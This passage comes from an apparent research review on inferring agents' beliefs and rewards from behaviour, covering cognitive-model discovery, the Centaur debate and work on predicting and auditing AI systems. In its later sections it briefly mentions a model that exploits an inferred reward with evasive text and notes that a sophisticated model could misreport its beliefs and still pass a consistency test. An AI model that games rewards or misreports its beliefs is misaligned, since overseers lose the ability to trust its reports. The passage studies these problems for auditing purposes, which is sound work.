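The full version fits real answers very well, but it also achieves, on average, 71% of the possible improvement on invented answers. Removing the curvature parameter lowers completeness by only 4 points and makes the model much more restrictive. Counting parameters would miss some of this, because two of the versions have two free parameters each, yet one is both more complete and more restrictive than the other.

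Anyone who widens a class of rational agents needs to measure both completeness and restrictiveness. A wider class never fits worse, so completeness alone can never count against adding another false belief. Testing on held-out data protects against fitting noise, but with enough data it also tends to favour the more flexible class. The extreme case is the softmax bus manager with unrestricted rewards, which fits almost any policy and so has a completeness of 100% and a restrictiveness of 0. Before adding a belief in linked boxes to the forager's model, a researcher could generate random foragers and check how many more of them the wider class would fit.

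Restrictiveness depends on which behaviour the researcher considers conceivable. It also treats all parameter values alike, although researchers usually expect some more than others. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (Einsiedler, 2026) therefore tests theories with parameter values drawn from earlier studies, without refitting them. Prospect theory kept 66% of the completeness it had when fitted to the data, while disappointment aversion, in which people give extra weight to results worse than they expected, kept only 3%. The same test could be applied to a fitted belief. If an animal really assumes a particular refill rate, the value fitted in one experiment should still predict well in the next.

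### Small networks, written programs and sparse equations

Agrawal and colleagues had to find the common feature in each list of errors themselves. Newer methods are designed to make the predictor itself easy to understand. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) trained networks that carry only a few numbers from one trial to the next. The training data were choices by monkeys, rats, mice and people in tasks where the chances of reward change over time. Networks with one to four units outperformed more than 30 standard models at predicting the animals' choices.

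With so few numbers, a researcher can plot how each outcome changes the animal's preference. Standard models with forgetting usually assume that values fade towards zero. In the network fitted to one monkey, the value of an option that had just gone unrewarded moved towards the value of the other option instead. Adding this rule to a standard model made it predict almost as well as the network. In an animal version of the two-step task, a reward after a rare transition pushed rats and mice towards indifference between the options. None of the standard models included either pattern.

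These rules fit better, but Ji-An and colleagues do not show that they come from false assumptions. The networks also predicted the animals' behaviour better than models of an ideal learner who knew how the task worked, which suggests that the animals were not behaving optimally. But the animals could have been reasoning well from a false belief, or following a rule of thumb that did not depend on any belief.

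The networks needed between 500 and 3,000 trials per animal to outperform the standard models. People rarely complete that many, so Ji-An and colleagues trained a large network on all subjects' choices and then, for each subject, trained a small network to imitate the large one. For one mouse, this reduced the number of trials needed from 3,000 to 350.

Other researchers have a language model write the candidate models as computer programs. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (Kwon, Seo and Lee, 2026) presents DisCo, a system that writes programs, fits them and has the language model improve the best ones. Kwon, Seo and Lee compared these programs with standard models on data from new participants, using the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better. On the two-step task, DisCo's programs averaged about 221 when the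 search started from a standard model, compared with 255 for the hybrid of planning and habit. The programs also scored better on a learning task and a memory task.

A program can score well by using data it shouldn't have, such as the choice it is supposed to predict or the outcomes of later trials. DisCo therefore changes the later data and rejects any program whose earlier predictions change too. It also asks the language model to remove parameters that are strongly correlated with one another or barely differ between people. This makes the remaining parameters easier to estimate, but they may still be wrong, as with the fixed effort cost at the lever. If everyone in an experiment held the same false belief, the parameter for that belief would hardly vary, so DisCo might remove it or replace it with a fixed number.

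*NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models* (2026) automates the search through the errors as well. One AI agent receives the cases in which a language model predicts choices in the two-step task better than a model of planning and habit, and proposes mechanisms that could explain the difference. Another agent then writes these mechanisms into a new model.

Sparse equation discovery starts from a list of possible terms and looks for an equation that fits well with as few of them as possible. Suppose a researcher knew the forager's belief b at every step and allowed the terms 1, b, b² and b³. With the rates used earlier, the method should keep only the first two and find that

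change in b = 0.1 − 0.11 × b.

This gives an assumed appearance rate of 0.1 and a disappearance rate of 0.01. But a researcher normally sees only actions, and the list of terms is itself a model class. None of these terms could describe an animal that expects food exactly eight steps after a press. *Discovering dynamical laws for speech gestures* (2025) notes that cognitive scientists have rarely used the best-known version of the method, though one group has applied it to human learning. A newer system, SPICE, trains neural networks to predict people's choices and then looks for sparse equations that describe them.

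### From a better rule to a false belief

Suppose one of these methods finds that an animal tends to return to options that have recently failed. This looks like the gambler's fallacy, the false belief that a run of losses makes a win more likely. The same equation could also describe an animal with a habit of repeating choices that rewards happen to interrupt, or one that expects food to build up in an empty box, which would be correct in many natural settings.

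In *Toward an automated science of the mind*, Jagadish, Rmus and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that automated searches can produce different programs that predict the same behaviour. They suggest requiring the programs to predict brain activity too, since each program implies that certain quantities, such as values or surprises, should appear there. This would help if the programs differ in how those quantities change, but a researcher would still have to decide which activity counts as a belief. A more direct test may be to give the animal long experience with boxes that never refill. If the pattern comes from an expectation that food builds up, it should gradually disappear, whereas a habit might remain.

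None of the methods described here has yet established that an agent holds a particular false belief. The closest of the earlier cases is the experiment in which Green, Kersten and Schrater corrected a belief and saw people's choices change.

### Whether Centaur can stand in for people

Training a new network for every task takes time and data, so some researchers hope to use one predictor for many tasks. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) built Centaur by training the language model Llama 3.1 70B on written records of 160 psychology experiments, with more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people. For people outside the training data, Centaur's average loss was 0.44 per choice, against 0.56 for models designed for each experiment, and it did better than those models in all but one experiment.

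Centaur also predicted a magic carpet version of the two-step task that was not in its training data. Its loss there was 0.51, compared with 0.61 for the hybrid model and 0.69 for guessing. If Centaur were the best possible predictor, the hybrid would be only about 45% complete. That may be unfair to the hybrid. Researchers usually fit such models separately to each person, and Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that predicting entirely new participants puts these models at a disadvantage.

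Namazova and colleagues mainly object that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person. Suppose someone chooses A 50 times and then B 50 times because the better option has changed. A model that repeats the previous choice 95% of the time has a loss of only 0.08 per choice, since it mispredicts only one switch. If it made its own choices, it would switch at random about once every 20 trials and ignore the rewards.

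When Namazova and colleagues let Centaur respond to its own earlier choices in a similar task, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. The original Llama model predicted choices less well than Centaur but adapted more like the simulated learner they used for comparison. Centaur also made many more errors than people in a card-sorting test it was not trained on.

The two teams disagree about a task in which people explore more when they have more choices left. Binz and colleagues report that Centaur earned about as much as people and explored to a similar degree. Namazova and colleagues found that it reproduced neither the effect of having more choices left nor people's improvement as the task went on. The teams measured different things, so Centaur may match people on some statistics and not on others. A simulation check on a rational agent model therefore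 needs to include the patterns that the task was designed to reveal.

Other critics argue that Centaur would not explain human thought even if it matched people perfectly. Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, say that it contains no explicit mechanisms of thought and could probably learn any behaviour with some regularity, including memories that get stronger over time. In the terms used above, its restrictiveness is very low. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) likewise argues that similar behaviour is not enough to show that Centaur works as people do.

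These objections count against Centaur as a theory, but a benchmark doesn't have to explain behaviour, only predict it from the information that people used. Earlier studies by Xie and Zhu and by Liu and Ding suggested that Centaur might rely mostly on patterns in previous choices. Oh and Gobet tested this on smaller models with the same kind of training, by removing parts of the written record in 27 experiments. Without the instructions, the models kept 84% of their advantage over chance. When the researchers also hid what participants had seen and what feedback they had received, the models did worse than chance, so previous choices alone were not enough for them to predict behaviour.

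Oh and Gobet's tests also show why such a ceiling is reliable only for familiar kinds of experiment. Models of very different sizes predicted about equally well on the experiments they had trained on, but the largest models were clearly better on 18 new experiments and showed no sign of having reached a limit. If a rational agent model predicts behaviour on a new task as well as one of these predictors does, both may be missing the same pattern.

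Using Centaur to replace participants is riskier than using it as a benchmark. Jagadish and colleagues propose a cycle in which AI systems design experiments, a model such as Centaur simulates the choices, and another system looks for theories to explain them. They say researchers must then test the results on people, and warn that the simulated choices may come from shortcuts or reflect mainly Western, educated populations. For example, Centaur might keep choosing an option that no longer gives rewards when people in the same experiment would have switched. The system looking for theories might then attribute the choices to a false belief that the rewards have not changed.

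## Predicting an AI system from its past decisions

Developers want to know how an AI system will behave in conditions where they haven't tested it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how much its past decisions can reveal about this. They consider every agent that could have made those decisions, not just the one that fits them best, and ask whether there is some decision that none of these agents would take.

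The assumption is that the system chooses the option with the best expected outcome according to its causal world model. Such a model is a set of rules for how each variable depends on the others and on unseen influences. It gives probabilities for what the system will observe and for what would happen if someone set one of the variables to a fixed value.

They also assume that the system is "grounded", meaning that it correctly predicts the effects of all its possible decisions in the environment where the researcher observed it. This is plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that environment. The researcher has to know which outcome the system is trying to improve, and needs records of what followed each decision.

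### Two models of the same patients

In the paper's example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B. Whether a treatment works depends on the patient's type and blood pressure. The five types are equally common, and nobody can tell which type a patient is. The table shows which treatments work for each type, both as things are and if a second drug gives everyone normal blood pressure. Two possible internal models of the AI differ on the second drug's effect.

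| Patient type | Blood pressure without the drug | What works without the drug | What works with the drug, model 1 | What works with the drug, model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal | B | B | B |
| 2 | Abnormal | B | Neither | A |
| 3 | Abnormal | A | B | A |
| 4 | Normal | Both | Both | Both |
| 5 | Abnormal | Neither | B | A |

Without the drug, A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and the two models agree on everything the researcher can observe. With the drug, model 1 implies that A works for 20% and B for 80%, so the system would choose B. Model 2 implies that A works for 80% and B for 40%, so it would choose A.

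Other internal models also fit the record. The drug changes nothing for the 40% of patients whose blood pressure is already normal, so in every such model, B works for all of these patients and A works for half. The record contains no information about how the drug would affect the other 60%, so B's overall success rate with the drug could be anywhere from 40% to 100%, and A's anywhere from 20% to 80%.

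Bellot and colleagues define the preference gap as the expected outcome of one decision minus that of another, according to the system's own model. The researcher can rule out A only if the lowest possible gap in favour of B is above zero, and vice versa. The gap in favour of B could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and the gap in favour of A as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so the system might choose either treatment.

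A system is weakly predictable if the researcher can rule out at least one decision, and strongly predictable if they can rule out all but one. With only two treatments, the definitions are equivalent.

### When the record rules out a decision

Theorem 1 of the paper covers interventions that fix a variable at a known value z. It states that the researcher can rule out a decision d* if and only if some alternative d would still be better when the unobserved cases go as badly as possible for d and as well as possible for d*. If outcomes range from 0 to 1 and c is what the system knows about the case, the condition is

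m × a / (a + u) − (m* × a* + u*) / (a* + u*) > 0.

Here a is the share of cases after decision d in which c and z already occurred together, and m is the average outcome in those cases. The intervention would change the cases in which the variable had some other value, and u is the share of these cases. The starred letters are the same quantities for d*. In the worst case for d, all the changed cases end up in situation c with an outcome of 0. In the best case for d*, they all end up in c with an outcome of 1.

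In the medical example the system knows nothing about the individual patient, which simplifies the condition. The share of all patients who have normal blood pressure and benefit from B must exceed the corresponding share for A by more than u, the share whose blood pressure the drug would change. The difference is 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2, but it would have to exceed 0.6. If 90% of patients already had normal blood pressure, and B worked for 80% of them and A for 60%, then with the drug B would work for at least 72% of all patients and A for at most 64%. The researcher could then rule out A. When the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure, the researcher can do this only if more than half the patients already have the blood pressure that the drug would give them.

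Bellot and colleagues also calculate what happens to the example under weaker assumptions:

| Assumption | Lowest gap in favour of B | Lowest gap in favour of A |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded system, drug fixes blood pressure | −0.4 | −0.8 |
| The system's probabilities may be wrong by up to 0.1 | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The system pursues its own measure of health, which is good in at least 90% of cases where the recorded outcome is good | −0.64 | −0.82 |
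| Blood pressure changes for unknown reasons, and 90% of patients now have the normal value | −0.55 | −1 |
| Something about blood pressure changes, but nobody knows what | −1 | −1 |

The second row's values are random-sampling estimates, and an exact calculation gives slightly lower values of −0.6 and −0.9. The lowest possible gap is −1, so in the last row the record doesn't help at all. If the system overlooks small differences between decisions, the left side of the condition must exceed a positive threshold instead of zero. Observing a system grounded in several environments tightens the bounds, as does knowing more about which variables influence which.

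Some of a system's beliefs cannot be inferred from its behaviour, even in the environment where it was observed. Under one definition of fairness, the system considers its decisions fair if it believes people would have done equally well as members of another group. Bellot and colleagues prove that no record of behaviour could show that the system considers its decisions unfair, or that it considers them nearly fair, because the record covers only how people did in the group they belonged to.

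### One best agent or all compatible agents

A method that returns a single best-fitting agent would have to choose between model 1 and model 2 by some standard other than fit, such as simplicity. If it chose model 1, it would predict treatment B with a clear advantage of 0.6. Across all compatible models, the advantage ranges from −0.4 to 0.8, so the developer can see that the record doesn't determine which treatment the system would choose.

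But the set also depends on assumptions. Grounding excludes many of the agents in earlier sections, including the seller in a Berk-Nash equilibrium, who predicts her sales correctly only at the price she charges. If a medical system has false beliefs about its treatments, its real model is outside the set, and it might make a decision that the researcher has ruled out. The researcher can sometimes tell from the record that the assumptions are wrong. A grounded system that wants good outcomes should usually choose B before the drug is introduced, so one that usually chose A would contradict them. But the researcher wouldn't detect a system that ranked the treatments correctly and was wrong about how well they work.

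Anyone acting on such a set must also decide how much weight to give each model. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) uses the ultimatum game to show how badly this can go. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and the other accepts or rejects the split. If they reject it, neither player gets anything. Suppose the sum is £100 and the responder considers any offer below £40 unfair. Accepting an unfair offer is worth the offer minus F, where F is how much the responder dislikes being treated unfairly. Rejecting it is worth I, the amount they expect to gain later from a reputation for toughness. They accept an unfair offer if it exceeds F + I.

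A responder with F = 15 and I = 5 accepts any offer above £20, and so does one with F = 5 and I = 15, so observing more of these games can't distinguish them. In a game that both players know is the last, reputation has no value and only F matters, so the first responder accepts anything above £15 and the second anything above £5.

Suppose the proposer gives the reputation explanation a probability of 90%. An offer just above £5 then has an expected payoff of about £85.50, slightly more than the £85 from an offer just above £15. The proposer makes the lower offer, and if the responder really does dislike unfairness, both get nothing. If the proposer had considered the two explanations equally likely, it would have made the higher offer and avoided this. Clifton is concerned that similar mistakes could lead AI systems into serious conflicts, for example if one mistakes a real threat for a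 bluff. Agents who are bargaining may also hide their reasons deliberately, which makes those reasons harder to infer.

### What an agent with many goals reveals

A researcher can learn more by giving an agent many different goals. In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) consider an agent that can follow instructions with several steps, such as going to one place and then another. The number of steps is the goal's depth, n. They assume that on every goal up to a certain depth, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible chance. They also assume that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent can see its current state and can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states never change.

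Suppose a robot's gripper picks up a cup on 70% of tries. A researcher gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can turn left and then pick up the cup at most k times in 100 tries, or turn right and then pick it up more than k times. The robot can't affect how often the gripper works, so it should choose the more probable result. A perfect robot turns right for every k up to 69 and left from 70 onwards, so the researcher can infer the 70% from where it switches. An imperfect robot may switch too early or too late, but not by much if the goal involves enough tries.

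If p is the real probability of some transition, Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate is off by at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

With p = 0.7 and δ = 0.2, this is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. By contrast, the behaviour of an agent that pursues only immediate results gives no information about these probabilities, even if the agent is perfect.

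The assumption of competence is hard to satisfy. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that an imperfect agent that bases its decisions only on its current state and goal can't keep its failure rate below a fixed limit as goals become arbitrarily deep. They instead test one transition at a time, and prove that an agent that does well on goals involving that transition must have a nearly correct estimate of the transition's probability. But their test needs the real probability as an input, so it can only check whether an agent knows something the researcher already knows.

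The original proof uses only n of the possible goals, so it is less demanding than it looks. Richens and colleagues also tried the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, but the average error in the recovered probabilities still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes act at random and to environments that the agent can't fully observe.

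The theorem's procedure recovers how the world works, because a competent agent has to be approximately right about it. But Richens and colleagues point out that if an agent is nearly optimal according to its own world model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is false. The method would therefore be useful for finding false beliefs, as long as the agent pursues its goals consistently.

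### Why the two results are compatible

The theorem is consistent with the medical example, where the researcher could not work out the system's world model, because it recovers only the probabilities of what follows each action in the existing environment. Models 1 and 2 give the same probabilities for these outcomes, and the researcher already knows them because of grounding. The models differ on what would happen if something other than the system's own treatment changed the patient's blood pressure.

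Richens and colleagues illustrate the difference with two variables that change at the same moment. Their joint probabilities can be the same whichever one causes the other, and an agent needs only those probabilities to pursue new goals in the same environment. But it needs to know which variable is the cause if it is to cope when someone changes one of them.

To recover the causes, the researcher has to observe the agent in changed environments. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent's decisions determine an approximate causal model if the agent performs nearly optimally under every local intervention, meaning any change to how a single variable behaves. For the medical system, these interventions include the drug that fixes blood pressure, so the researcher would need to see the decisions they were trying to predict.

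### Whether language models act on beliefs

These results assume that an agent's decisions follow from consistent beliefs. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested this on language models with four medical diagnosis tasks. They asked each model for the probability that a patient had a condition. In a separate conversation, they asked it to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. If the stated probability is the belief behind the decision, two things should be true:

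- The decision should contain no further information about whether the patient is ill. Suppose a model gives two groups of patients the same 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only one group. If more people in that group turn out to be ill, the model's decisions used information that its stated probability left out.
- As the stated probability rises, the model's choices should shift towards actions that are better when the patient is ill.

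All 16 combinations of model and task failed the test of further information. The failures were fairly small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1. Knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for those two models and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout. On the other test, nine combinations clearly passed and one clearly failed.

Yamin and colleagues prove that a model that passes both tests behaves like some approximately rational agent with the stated beliefs, whatever that agent values. They assume that the value of an action depends only on whether the patient is ill. If it could depend on every detail of the case, some set of values would explain any behaviour, as with the bus manager's unrestricted rewards. Passing also doesn't prove that a model is honest, because a sufficiently sophisticated one could misreport its beliefs and still pass.

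Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, infer the belief from many answers instead of relying on one. They asked nine language models 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, finding the werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of social science experiments. They assumed that a single hidden belief z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 answers to a case. For a yes-or-no decision, the formula is

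P(yes) = sigmoid(α + β × ln(z / (1 − z))), with β above 0.

As z rises, the model therefore becomes more likely to act. Smolin and Wilder inferred z from some of the answers and used it to predict the rest. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly 80% to 95% of the time. They were much less accurate for weaker models.

They tried wider model classes, with two hidden numbers instead of one or a more flexible curve, but neither predicted noticeably better. They also fitted the formula to answers from two areas and two ways of describing the decision, then used it to predict answers in a third area with a third description, similar to the transfer tests in the section on interval timing. The predictions remained accurate for the most capable models, which is good evidence that the inferred belief is more than a summary of the answers used to fit it.

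The descriptions were equivalent for anyone who maximises expected payoff. For example, a model might be told to act if the probability is above 33%, to treat a missed case as twice as bad as a false alarm, or to consider a bet at two to one. Weaker models often needed a higher probability before they would bet. The strongest model shown, GPT-5.6 Terra, came close to the correct threshold in every version. Smolin and Wilder note that reluctance to bet could be a dislike of risk rather than an inconsistency.

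A language model may not have one fixed belief about a case, though. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in the models' probabilities depended on which reasoning the model had just written. A researcher who pooled many runs would be averaging over different beliefs.

### Inferring what language models want

Rewards are harder to infer for agents that act over many steps. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents (2026)* argues that the usual assumptions of inverse reinforcement learning are unlikely to hold for such agents, and looks for goal-related information inside the model instead.

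In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) combined the two approaches. The language model gpt-oss-20b had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal on a small grid, which was presented as text. Across 200 runs, it made 3,194 decisions. The researchers estimated the model's beliefs about its situation from its internal activity, and used inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much it valued each state. They measured how much value it lost by not taking the best action according to those beliefs and values. The average loss was 0.47 when the model had to answer immediately and 0.27 when it reasoned first.

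Okcu and colleagues conclude that some failures come from how the model uses information it already has. In three examples, it correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and walked into the wall anyway. But the inferred values predicted only 29% of its actions on new data without reasoning and 45% with it. Guessing among four directions would get 25%. With such a poor fit, much of the measured loss could come from errors in the inferred values. The model may have been acting consistently on values that the researchers did not recover.

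An inferred reward is easier to check when the researchers know the real one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write less toxic text, using scores from a toxicity classifier as the reward. They tried to recover the reward by comparing what the models wrote before and after training. They assumed that the trained model's text usually had the higher reward, and that the reward was a weighted sum of features of the text. They inferred a probability distribution over the weights, rather than a single best-fitting set, and updated it in five rounds, each with new data.

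To test the result, Bou and colleagues used the average inferred reward to train the original model again. After one round of data, the reward's weights were still very uncertain, and the model learned to exploit the reward by writing evasive fragments that were neither toxic nor useful. With the reward from later rounds, the model wrote sensible text, and its toxicity fell about as much as with the real reward. The test is demanding because training pushes the model towards text that was not in the original comparisons, where a wrong reward is most likely to fail.

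The distribution over the weights also became much narrower with each round. Bou and colleagues interpret this as a reduction in ambiguity, which is correct as long as the real reward is a weighted sum of those features. But their formula depends only on the reply, not on the prompt. If a model had learned to avoid insults except when a user asked for help with a film script, its reward would be outside the model class, and further rounds would only narrow the distribution around the wrong weights.
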